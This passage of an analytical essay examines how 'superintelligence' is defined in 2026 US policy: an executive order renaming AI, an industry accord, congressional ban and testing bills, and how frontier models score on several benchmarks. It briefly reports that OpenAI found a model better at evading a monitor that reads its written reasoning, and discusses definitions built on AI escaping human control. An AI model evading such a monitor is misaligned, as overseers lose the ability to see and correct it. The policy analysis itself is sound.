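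The test of success is much less demanding, because the controls and audits are meant to show that the technology is "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. If a developer trained a model to break into other people's computers, a model that did so would be operating as intended. The separate controls on cybersecurity might still catch such a model, but the accord does not set a level of hacking ability at which a model would be too dangerous to deploy.

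The companies also decide most other questions. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets up no common government-appointed auditor or single testing method, and that the signatories will instead meet regularly to agree on standards. With no shared definition, a company could decide that its second-best model was no longer at the frontier and exempt it. An auditor might object, but the accord gives no outsider the power to overrule the company.

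The accord places duties only on the companies that signed it, regardless of how capable their models are. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the White House meeting but did not sign. A new company that built the world's most capable model would have no duties either. A voluntary agreement can work this way because each signatory knows that it has signed, but a law has to identify the companies it covers by some feature of their products or business.

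The accord raises the possibility of a law, saying "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". If Congress used the term in the accord's title, with the order's definition, the maker of a spam filter would need an external auditor and a special committee of its board. If it used "frontier model", it would have to decide which models qualify. The signatories avoided that choice, which did little harm in a page of voluntary commitments. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that, in remarks that day, Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, so a law did not seem close.

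Trump called the accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution". He also said at the event, "Whoever wins super intelligence wins." This is hard to reconcile with his own order, which uses the term so broadly that it already covers spam filters and sets no point at which anyone has won. The remark makes more sense if "super intelligence" has its older meaning of a machine far more capable than today's.

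### The Super Intelligence Force

When Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, he presented it as a follow-up to the accord. According to his post, quoted in Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, the Force will coordinate federal efforts to "ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". The word "continues" implies that super intelligence already exists. The quoted parts of the announcement don't define the term, but the order's broad definition presumably applies because the Force belongs to the executive branch.

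The group's membership also suggests a broad remit. Besides Clayton, who runs the intelligence agencies, Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* lists the Pentagon's head of research, the director of the office that manages the federal workforce, and the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers. The workforce director's inclusion is easier to explain if the group deals with office software and jobs as well as machines that might escape human control.

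The Force imposes no requirements on any model. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and the federal government's role, so the report is due about 1 February 2027 if the period began with the announcement. Kratsios's proposed definition was due two months before that, so Trump could change the meaning of "super intelligence" while the Force was still writing its report. The Force answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Republic World's *After White House Meet With AI CEOs, Trump Taps Jay Clayton*. It will also consult AI companies, consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure.

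These groups may not all want to discuss the same systems. A bank might ask about programs that detect fraud, and a church about chatbots that lonely people treat as friends. Clayton told The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", which suggests he was thinking mainly of the most advanced models. In *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge*, an article on the conservative site RedState, Christoph (2026) sees the difficulty as restraining AI without giving up the American advantage. These two aims conflict much more for frontier models than for fraud detection, so the Force could make its work easier by saying which systems each recommendation covers.

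### How companies define superintelligence

Several AI companies used the word "superintelligence" in their own ways long before Trump adopted it. OpenAI used it to describe both a danger and a goal. In a May 2023 post, Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, defined superintelligence as "future AI systems dramatically more capable than even AGI". This threshold definition is vague because it depends on what AGI means and how large a difference counts as "dramatic". They proposed an international authority, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, for projects above a certain level of capability. Models below that level would be exempt from this kind of regulation.

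That proposal is close to what Kratsios rejected at the Security Council three years later. It also depended on the distinction between superintelligence and ordinary AI, which the new label removes. OpenAI warned in July 2023 that superintelligence could lead to human extinction, but the company also wanted to build it. In January 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI was now aiming for "superintelligence in the true sense of the word".

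Sutskever left OpenAI and in June 2024 helped found Safe Superintelligence, a company that announced "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". The word "safe" implies that superintelligence could be dangerous, but the announcement includes no test of capability, so an outsider could not tell from it when the company had reached its goal.

Meta has used "superintelligence" mainly for a product. In July 2025 Zuckerberg promised "personal superintelligence" for everyone, an assistant that would help people pursue their own goals and might work through devices such as smart glasses. He acknowledged that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns, but he described what it would do for its owner and did not specify how capable it had to be. An assistant could be very helpful in these ways and still be worse than the best people at most intellectual work, in which case it would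 not be a superintelligence under a threshold definition.

Microsoft presents superintelligence as a goal and includes safety in its definition. In November 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft AI, described "humanist superintelligence" as very advanced AI that always works in the service of people. He preferred systems that focus on particular problems, such as medical diagnosis, to an unlimited machine with a high degree of autonomy. Unlike Bostrom's definition, his could include a program that diagnosed diseases better than any doctor but could do nothing else.

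The word "always" is a more serious problem for anyone who wants to use the definition in a law, because a machine that stopped serving people would no longer count as a humanist superintelligence, however capable it was. This is reasonable for a company describing what it hopes to build, but a treaty that restricted only humanist superintelligence would not cover the disobedient machine that Good feared.

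## Bills and public statements that would prohibit superintelligence

Enforcing a ban on superintelligence requires some way to recognise it, so supporters of a ban use the word as a threshold. Since 2025, a public statement with tens of thousands of signatures, two bills in the US Congress and a campaign in the British Parliament have used it this way. They set different thresholds, and only the bills discuss how an official might tell that a company was about to cross one.

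### One sentence and two conditions

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published its Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist, among the first signatories. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reports more than 50,000 signatures, including five from Nobel laureates. The institute's newsletter, *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, gives a later total of more than 65,000.

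The statement is a single sentence calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is "strong public buy-in" and a "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and keep it under control. The sentence doesn't define superintelligence, but an introductory paragraph nearly does. *New statement calls for not building superintelligence* reprints that paragraph, which says that leading companies want to build a superintelligence able to "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".

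This definition is close to Bostrom's, but "all humans" makes clear that a superintelligence must outperform even the best humans, which his 2014 version left unclear. A machine that only equalled the best scientists, lawyers and programmers would not qualify, so a company could build an AGI without breaking the ban. The same paragraph lists the harms that worry the signatories, and some of them, such as lost jobs and lost civil liberties, could come from much weaker systems that the ban would not cover.

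The two conditions are necessary but not sufficient for lifting the ban. It is "not lifted before" both are met, so a government could keep it even after that. The statement doesn't name anyone to judge either condition. Scientists would have to agree about a machine that did not exist yet, using evidence from weaker ones, and they disagree about whether safety methods that work on weak systems will keep working on strong ones. Public buy-in could mean a referendum, an opinion poll or a vote in a legislature, and the statement doesn't specify which country's public has to buy in.

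These gaps matter little in a petition. Bannon and Prince Harry would probably disagree about which institution should make the decision, but the wording let both of them sign without discussing it. The gaps matter more when legislators borrow the words. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a moratorium on new AI data centres, and the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) quotes the statement in support, alongside an open letter that had asked laboratories to pause training systems "more powerful than GPT-4". But the moratorium itself would apply to the construction of data centres. Inspectors could enforce it without a definition of superintelligence, though it would also stop data centres intended for harmless services.

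### The Hawley-Blumenthal definition

Three weeks before the statement appeared, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill with a much fuller definition. Their *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* defines "artificial superintelligence" as AI that has, or "can easily be modified to exhibit", three characteristics.

One requirement in the bill is autonomy, which Bostrom's definition leaves out. The AI must be able to make a device or software work "autonomously and effectively for long stretches of time in open-ended environments", in pursuit of broad objectives. A tester could give a system a large job and see how long it continued without help, but the bill doesn't define a long stretch, which could be a day or a year. A chatbot that only answers questions would seem to fail this requirement, but the phrase about easy modification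 probably covers it, because a programmer can turn a chatbot into an agent with a fairly short program that carries out its answers and feeds back the results.

The AI must also "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains or tasks". The word "match" makes this a much lower threshold, since other writers call a system that equals people at most tasks an AGI. "Most" is also easier to satisfy than Bostrom's "virtually all", and the bill doesn't specify whether the comparison is with typical humans or the best ones.

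The last characteristic is the ability to escape control. The AI must "potentially exhibit the capacity" to alter or improve itself unaided, in ways that "could plausibly circumvent human control or oversight". Because the wording combines "potentially", "could" and "plausibly", a tester would have to show little more than that an escape was conceivable. It is unclear whether the clause's final words, "posing substantial and unprecedented risks to humanity", are a further requirement or just a comment. If they are a requirement, the word "unprecedented" might exclude an AI that poses the same risks as an earlier one.

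A system must have all three characteristics to count as an artificial superintelligence under the bill, so a machine smarter than everyone alive would not qualify if it could not alter itself. The definition also builds on the bill's definition of AI, which refers to "human-defined objectives" and so has the same possible loophole as the statutory definition used in Trump's order.

These faults matter less because the bill wouldn't ban superintelligence. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy to help Congress judge whether AI systems might reach superintelligence. If that seemed likely, the department would also propose ways of "preventing or managing" it, including "potential nationalization". All the compulsory duties depend instead on a proxy, the amount of computation used in training. They apply to developers of any system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations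 (a hundred trillion trillion). Those developers would have to join the programme and hand over code, training data and the model itself on request. A developer that refused could not deploy the system and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

An engineer can estimate the computation for a training run in advance, and the bill counts a company as a developer once it takes steps to start one, so the proxy can apply before the system exists. The three characteristics can mostly be tested only after the system exists. The bill doesn't assign anyone to declare that a particular system is a superintelligence. The energy secretary would collect the evidence and send Congress a detailed plan for permanent oversight within 360 days of enactment, with yearly updates, and Congress would decide what to do.

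Researchers who worry about superintelligence have generally wanted more than testing, but at least one group thought this bill was a good start. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), from the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls the bill "an exciting step" and finds only "a handful of small issues" in it. This enthusiasm makes sense if the aim is to give the government people who understand these systems before it has to make decisions about them, since a rough definition is good enough for that purpose.

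### The Sanders-Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, proposed a ban on superintelligence. Sanders' office announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act as "forthcoming" on 3 September 2026 in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Sanders introduced it in the Senate on 23 September as S. 5493, and Casar introduced it in the House the next day as H.R. 10538, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

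The sponsors changed their description of the prohibited system during those three weeks. The earlier wording is from Sanders and Casar's summary in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The later wording is from their press release of 23 September, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

| | Hawley-Blumenthal bill, 2025 | Sanders-Casar summary, 3 September 2026 | Sanders-Casar release, 23 September 2026 |
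|---|---|---|---|
| Performance compared with humans | Match or exceed | Match or exceed | Exceed |
| Breadth | Most domains or tasks | A broad range of domains or tasks | Most domains |
| Long autonomous operation | Required | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Danger to humanity | Required as well, through self-modification that could escape control | Enough by itself, if the system could disempower humanity | Enough by itself, if the system could destroy or disempower humanity |

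The later version requires more ability. A system that matched people in law, medicine and programming might have counted under the 3 September version, since three professions are arguably a broad range, but the 23 September version requires a system to outperform people in most domains. The sponsors also removed a reference to "undermining" the US government and kept only overthrowing it, which was wise because someone could accuse almost any program that writes political propaganda of undermining a government. The threshold is still lower than the Future of Life Institute's. Any margin over humans is enough, and the text again doesn't specify which humans.

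The bigger difference from Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, which makes danger one of three things a system must have, is that Sanders and Casar's definition uses the word "or", so danger is enough without general intelligence. A program that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity with engineered diseases would be illegal even if it could do nothing else. A purely general definition would miss such specialized systems. However, no inspector can find out by experiment whether a machine is able to overthrow the government. Inspectors would have to measure smaller abilities, such as breaking into computers or persuading people, and judge from those whether it could.

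The bill also restricts systems well short of superintelligence. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that it bans those with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. According to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, Casar told reporters that the bill was aimed at "recursive self-improvement". This is the process Good described, in which machines design better machines, so the sponsors are trying to prevent an intelligence explosion. Deception is an odder criterion because, read literally, it might cover a poker program that bluffs.

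The bill would also pause the development of advanced AI. According to The Standard, the pause generally covers systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Hawley-Blumenthal figure. Until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and safety rules in place, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or deploy an unreleased one. Afterwards, companies would have to submit plans before development and get approval before public deployment.

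Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* says that company decision-makers and unaffiliated individuals who recklessly break certain provisions of the bill could go to prison for up to 20 years, and that companies could forfeit assets and intellectual property. Sanders and Casar's summary compares the prison terms with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. It also includes a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains as dissolving a company and cancelling its charter.

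The new department would decide whether a system qualified as superintelligence, with advice from a board of scientists. The other texts are less clear about who decides. The department could order a company to disconnect a system from the internet or disable it, and would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. But it might not be able to decide in time. Before training began, it could check a company's plans and computation, but could only predict whether the finished system would exceed people across most domains. This seems to be why the bill doesn't rely on the definition of superintelligence to stop anyone at the planning stage.

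The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, reports that Democrats then won both chambers in the November midterms, and that Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona asked her party to make the ban a priority. Unfinished bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce theirs in January 2027 and could revise its definition of superintelligence then. Trump could veto the bill if it passed.

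### The campaign at Westminster

By December 2025, more than 100 British MPs and peers had backed a statement from the campaign group ControlAI that calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems, but not a ban. The statement warns that superintelligent systems would endanger national and global security. It gives no test for "superintelligent" or "most powerful", and doesn't say which official would apply one.

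The campaigners were largely asking the government to keep a promise in Labour's 2024 election manifesto, which had committed to binding regulation of the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. Ministers had brought in no such law by the end of 2025, and the government replied to the campaign that existing rules already covered AI. Those rules do cover many uses of AI, such as medical devices, but a regulator of medical devices has no obvious reason to inspect a general-purpose model that is still in training. The manifesto's wording also has a practical advantage over a ban on superintelligence, because ministers can identify a handful of companies without first agreeing on how intelligent a machine must be to count as superintelligent.

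### Whether a ban would be empty or too broad

Opponents can argue that a ban would be either too vague to enforce or too broad. If the law leaves superintelligence undefined, or defines it as something nobody can test for, no company will ever clearly break it. If officials instead define it by traits they can observe, the law will cover ordinary research and products already on the market.

*Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, makes the second complaint. Its subheading says that AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban, "by its sponsors' own account". The sponsors' press release supports this, saying that AI models can already get around restrictions to hack into computers, create new viruses and automate research into smarter AI. At least the last two are close to the bill's precursor characteristics.

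Sanders and Casar could reply that they meant the bill to cover today's systems. Casar said that it would "immediately halt other dangerous AI capabilities", which makes sense only if some systems have those capabilities or soon will. He also said that it would not pause all AI, and hoped that the technology would lead to medical breakthroughs. But even if the coverage is intentional, the bill's name is misleading, because a voter who hears that Congress may ban superintelligence will probably think of a future machine, while the bill could affect an update that a developer plans to release next month.

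American courts can strike down a criminal law that doesn't give people fair notice of what it forbids, and "exceeds human cognitive performance" gives poor notice when the penalty is 20 years in prison. The recklessness requirement would help a little. In criminal law, recklessness usually means knowingly ignoring a serious risk, so prosecutors would probably have to show that a developer knew the project might produce a forbidden system, but the developer would still need to know which systems are forbidden.

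The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) defended the Future of Life Institute's statement by applying its ban to actions rather than systems. He reads it as forbidding any action with "a substantial chance of being the proximate cause of superintelligence coming into being". The ban can then apply before anyone has built a system, and it would not cover the thousands of projects that have almost no chance of producing a superintelligence. He adds that many of the ban's loudest opponents don't expect superintelligence within the next few years. If they are right, he argues, a reasonable version of the ban would hardly affect AI development in that time.

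His second point works only if the regulator shares the opponents' forecast. A researcher who is sure that superintelligence is fifty years away still has reason to fear an official who thinks it is two years away, because the official decides which projects have a substantial chance of producing it. The first point is better, but it replaces the problem of defining a machine with that of estimating a probability, and experts disagree about that probability at least as much as about the word.

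The Hawley-Blumenthal duties and the Sanders-Casar pause avoid both arguments by using a proxy. They depend on counting operations, so nobody has to define superintelligence. A developer can know before starting whether a run will pass 10²⁵, which gives it fair notice that the definition of superintelligence does not. But the count is a poor measure of danger. A limit based on it would stop a large model built to study proteins and allow a smaller, dangerous one trained more efficiently. Supporters can reasonably answer that a precautionary rule is meant to stop some harmless projects. How many it should stop is a political question, and a pause that ends when the rules are ready does less harm than a permanent ban with the same errors.

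Regulators can also correct a threshold as the technology changes. The Sanders-Casar bill would have the secretary of the new department adjust the number every year, while the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would only let the energy secretary propose a new definition, which would take effect once Congress passed a joint resolution approving it. The yearly adjustment is faster, but it gives one official great power over the industry. A secretary who disliked the pause might set the number so high that it covered nobody. Requiring a joint resolution guards against that, but would probably leave the old number in force for years after it had stopped making sense.

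Some people who fear superintelligence doubt that a ban is the right response. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that Sanders and Casar "deserve credit" but that he preferred "a more measured approach". Others object to a mandatory pause in the United States without an agreement that binds other countries. The bill would direct the new department to work with the State Department to seek such agreements, but the American pause would not depend on them.

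On the whole, the objection succeeds against the permanent ban, whose heaviest penalties depend on the words that are hardest to test, but fails against the pause, which relies mainly on a number that engineers can calculate. A drafter who wanted to keep both could forbid training above a certain amount of computation without a licence, and use the definition of superintelligence only to guide the officials who grant licences. The officials would still have to debate what the definition meant, but nobody would be imprisoned for misinterpreting it.

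### One word with two meanings in American law

Trump's renaming of artificial intelligence makes these bills harder to draft. On 22 September 2026, the day before Sanders introduced his bill, Trump told the UN General Assembly that his government would "only encourage superintelligence". He had just said that "super" would replace "artificial" in the name of the technology, so he was promising to encourage AI in general. Casar replied the next day that experts were warning that superintelligence "could kill countless numbers of people", and added, "but Donald Trump says he wants to encourage it". Casar was using the older meaning, so although the two men do disagree about regulation, they were talking about different things in this exchange.

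The confusion would probably do little harm in court, because judges follow the definition in the law they are applying. Both bills define their own term, "artificial superintelligence", and Trump's definition applies only for the purposes of his order. If the Sanders-Casar bill became law, nobody could go to prison for making a spam filter merely because the Food and Drug Administration would call it super intelligence.

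The order directs officials to stop using the term "artificial intelligence" but exempts statutory documents, so the Department of Artificial Intelligence could presumably keep the name Congress had given it. Its staff would have to write to companies about "super intelligence", which would mostly be legal, and "artificial superintelligence", which would always be a crime. The similarity of the terms might well lead a small company to consult a lawyer.

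The permanent definition that Kratsios had to propose could cause more serious trouble, because his instructions included drafting amendments to other laws. If Congress replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" throughout federal law, the Hawley-Blumenthal definition, which begins with "artificial intelligence that exhibits" certain characteristics, would describe artificial superintelligence as a dangerous kind of super intelligence. This would be logically sound, but few readers would understand it without help. If Congress instead defined super intelligence by a high threshold, federal law would contain two thresholds with almost the same name, and a system could meet one but not the other.

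No bill or agency appears to have addressed the overlap. Hawley and Blumenthal wrote their bill a year before the renaming. Sanders and Casar introduced theirs just after Trump's speech but several days before he signed the order, so they could not have referred to its definition. The agencies that have explained the new label, such as the Food and Drug Administration, say what it replaces but do not mention the older meaning or the bills.

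A reintroduced bill could settle the matter for judges with one sentence stating that "artificial superintelligence" does not mean SI as Executive Order 14434 defines it. Sanders and Casar could also replace the term with a list of forbidden abilities, which would make the bill easier to test but much harder to reduce to a slogan. Neither change would help diplomats much, because the bill would have the State Department seek agreements to ban superintelligence, and foreign negotiators would have heard the American president use that word for the technology he wanted them to buy.

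## Whether the word fits the systems in use in 2026

The White House presents the new name as a more accurate description that conveys "the true capabilities of the technologies being developed today", according to its fact sheet, quoted in MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. Whether the name is accurate depends on the system and the definition. No system in use in 2026 appears to meet the older threshold definition. But the best ones get nearly full marks on tests on which machines scored close to zero not long before, and a lawyer could argue that they already meet the definition in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill.

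### Four systems and four definitions

GPT-6.2 Astra represents the frontier models in the table. OpenAI launched it on 17 November 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). A rival such as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 would probably get the same verdicts, because these verdicts don't depend on small differences between the leading models.

| System | US interim definition | Bostrom's definition (2014) | Hawley-Blumenthal definition | Levels grid |
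|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | Yes, if it learns from data | No | No | Narrow; level untested |
| Chess engine (Stockfish) | Yes | No | No | Narrow, Level 5 |
| Frontier model (GPT-6.2 Astra) | Yes | No | Arguable | General, probably Level 2 |
| Hypothetical system better than all experts at everything | Yes, if people set its objectives | Yes, if the margin is large | Almost certainly | General, Level 5 |

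Whether a spam filter counts as super intelligence under Trump's order depends on how the filter works. The order borrows its definition of AI from *15 U.S.C. § 9401*, under which AI systems perceive an environment, "abstract such perceptions into models through analysis in an automated manner" and use those models to formulate options. A filter that has learned from millions of messages what junk looks like does all this. A filter that only blocks messages containing words from a fixed list probably doesn't, so it might not be super intelligence even under the order. Neither filter comes near the other thresholds, since sorting mail is one task.

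Stockfish perceives a virtual environment, the chessboard, and recommends moves. It evaluates positions with a neural network, a program trained on examples, so it also satisfies the second sentence. It fails to meet Bostrom's definition and the bill's only because its abilities are too narrow.

The hypothetical system in the last row, which is slightly better than every expert, might not meet Bostrom's definition. It would probably meet the bill's conditions on autonomy and self-alteration, because it would be better than the best AI researchers and hackers. Its developer's best defence would be that the system was safe and so lacked the "unprecedented risks" the bill mentions.

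### Mathematics and unfamiliar games

The frontier model is the only row where the verdict depends on test results. The most impressive results are in mathematics. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems, created by the research organisation Epoch AI, whose answers a computer can check. At its launch in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 97.6% in September 2026 and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because in between Epoch corrected errors in many of its problems and reduced Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43, but errors can't explain a rise of that size.

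The test measures whether a model can find answers that the people who wrote the problems already know. Few mathematicians could solve the whole set, since it covers many specialties, so the score is good evidence of superhuman breadth within mathematics. It doesn't test whether a model can choose a question worth asking. An answer that no mathematician had found would be stronger evidence, and there may be one. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, mentions a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, produced with Claude's help and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. He had not yet examined the claim. If the proof is right, it would still show superiority in only one field, as Stockfish does in chess, though mathematics is a far more important field.

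ARC-AGI-3 tests something closer to general intelligence. It consists of small interactive games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. People can solve every game. In March 2026 the best model scored 0.50%. In September the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, gave GPT-6 Astra two scores, 62.7% and 99.9% (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize Foundation, 2026).

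The difference comes from the harness, the software that shows the model each state of the game and passes on its moves. The lower score used a standard harness, which treats every company's models alike. The higher one used a harness with features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in view as a game goes on. ARC Prize uses the lower figure to compare models, which is fair to OpenAI's rivals. The higher figure is arguably more relevant for judging what the technology can do, because customers also use a model together with its maker's software. But even a perfect score would only show that the model had caught up with people at learning unfamiliar games, not that it greatly exceeds them. ARC Prize said it was not claiming that Astra was even an AGI.

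### How long a task a model can finish

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a task a model can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its researchers first estimate how long a human expert needs for each task. They then let the model attempt the tasks and fit a logistic curve to the results, which predicts the chance of success from the length of the task. In its simplest form the curve is

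p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

where p is the chance of success, t is the time an expert needs, β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's time horizon. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half. A horizon of 40 hours therefore means that the model would probably succeed at about half of the tasks that take an expert 40 hours. The model itself might finish in one hour or run for several days.

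The newest results are in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published on 20 November. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) reports, relying on an article in The Information, that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If that rate continued, models could finish tasks that take a person about ten working weeks a year later.

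A week is far longer than the 30 seconds that the same method gave for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, but the estimates are rough. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection, so METR had few left that could show where it would fail. METR has since added longer tasks. The trend does not seem to result from changes to the tasks, because when METR (2026) revised its collection in January and re-estimated 14 models, most of the new figures fell within the earlier margins of error.

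Critics object more to what the horizon leaves out. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, points out that a 50% success rate is far from reliable, and that METR's tasks were all in software development when he wrote in May 2026. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, lists differences between the tasks and real work that METR had acknowledged: a computer could score every task automatically, no other agents interfered, and few tasks penalized a single mistake. A week's work that is half correct is valuable if a manager can easily tell which half, but otherwise the manager has to check it all and may find it quicker to do the job.

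### Judgement and human help

METR's November update addresses part of this criticism by adding open-ended tasks, and the results support the critics. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises two of these tasks. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. It also asked models to score philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people. The article plausibly attributes these results to companies' use of reinforcement learning to improve their models. This kind of training rewards correct answers and works best where a computer can check them.

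OpenAI's figures on its own research show a similar weakness. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours. The agents succeeded in 79% of cases when monitoring training runs but in only 25% when writing the code that serves a finished model to users. OpenAI concludes that people are "still central to AI development".

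In METR's tests, the 50% success point was at tasks of about a week, while in OpenAI's daily work it was apparently below four hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the companies' internal data are a better guide than the tests and that the gap is widening. The internal data are closer to ordinary work, which depends on other people, unwritten habits and old code, but they don't come from a controlled test. As the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) notes, OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they gave the agents as the models improved. If they gave the agents increasingly hard tasks, the success rate would understate the progress.

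The same article reports that the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra still came mostly from people, though one researcher credited an agent with important ideas. In a survey of 101 research staff, the median answer was that a team would give up 40% of its members for three months to keep its agents. Staff evidently find the agents very useful, but a very useful assistant can still depend on someone else to decide what is worth doing.

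Anthropic's case is similar but harder to check. METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's data, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown since October 2025 at about 1.9 times the earlier rate (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI, but found that human researchers remained in control and used the models mainly as assistants. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warned that the scores cover tasks that are easy to verify and may exaggerate the real improvement. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement. The finding describes a partial version of Good's intelligence explosion, in which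 machines help to design better machines but people still do much of the designing.

Cost is another measure of how far people remain ahead of AI agents. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and an AI agent would achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value only below that budget. METR measured this on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and found horizons between $0 and $3,300 for six models. All six predate GPT-6 Astra, so the figures may be out of date. The agents did well on cheap, easy improvements but fell behind as the problems got harder.

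Even on well-defined office work, the newest models are inconsistent. According to IBTimes UK, OpenAI told customers that GPT-6.2 Astra was correct on all five attempts for 62.5% of the questions in a benchmark about real spreadsheets and reports. It got the other 37.5% wrong at least once, so a company using its answers would need to know which group each question belonged to.

Experts who forecast AI do not generally think that today's systems are AGI, let alone superintelligence. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) defines AGI as a system better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming that AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with a record of accurate predictions) in 2047. The institute surveyed its experts in April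 and May, before GPT-6 Astra appeared, and has said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The dates may well be too late, but the error would have to be much larger for superintelligence to exist already, because Bostrom's definition requires more than the 90th percentile.

### The verdicts on the frontier model

GPT-6.2 Astra is not broad enough to meet Bostrom's definition. Its predecessor probably outperforms nearly everyone at solving mathematical problems it is given, and "virtually all domains" allows for a few weaknesses. But almost every intellectual occupation involves choosing a research question, judging an argument and noticing that a job has gone wrong, so a system that does these things worse than people is behind in too many domains to qualify.

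It is harder to decide whether the Hawley-Blumenthal definition fits. A system only has to "match" people at "most" tasks, and if the comparison is with ordinary people, GPT-6.2 Astra may do so already. It can also work on long tasks without help, though the bill requires it to do so "effectively," a generous description of a system that fails at half of them. The remaining condition concerns whether a system can alter itself in ways that could plausibly escape human control. OpenAI rated the model "High" for AI self-improvement, its first public release with that rating, according to Zvi Mowshowitz. He also quotes OpenAI as admitting that in some tests the model was better than its predecessor at evading a monitor that reads its written reasoning. A developer could reply that people still supply most of the ideas for improving the models, so the model does not improve itself unaided. The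 bill's wording is loose enough that a court could accept either argument.

Based on its results in mathematics and office work, the model probably reaches Level 2 of the grid, the standard of the median skilled adult, on written tasks. OpenAI's researchers are much better at their jobs than the median programmer, so an agent that disappoints them can still meet this standard. This is a guess, because nobody has run the full set of tests that Morris and colleagues had in mind. The model does not reach Level 5, for the same reason that it does not meet Bostrom's definition.

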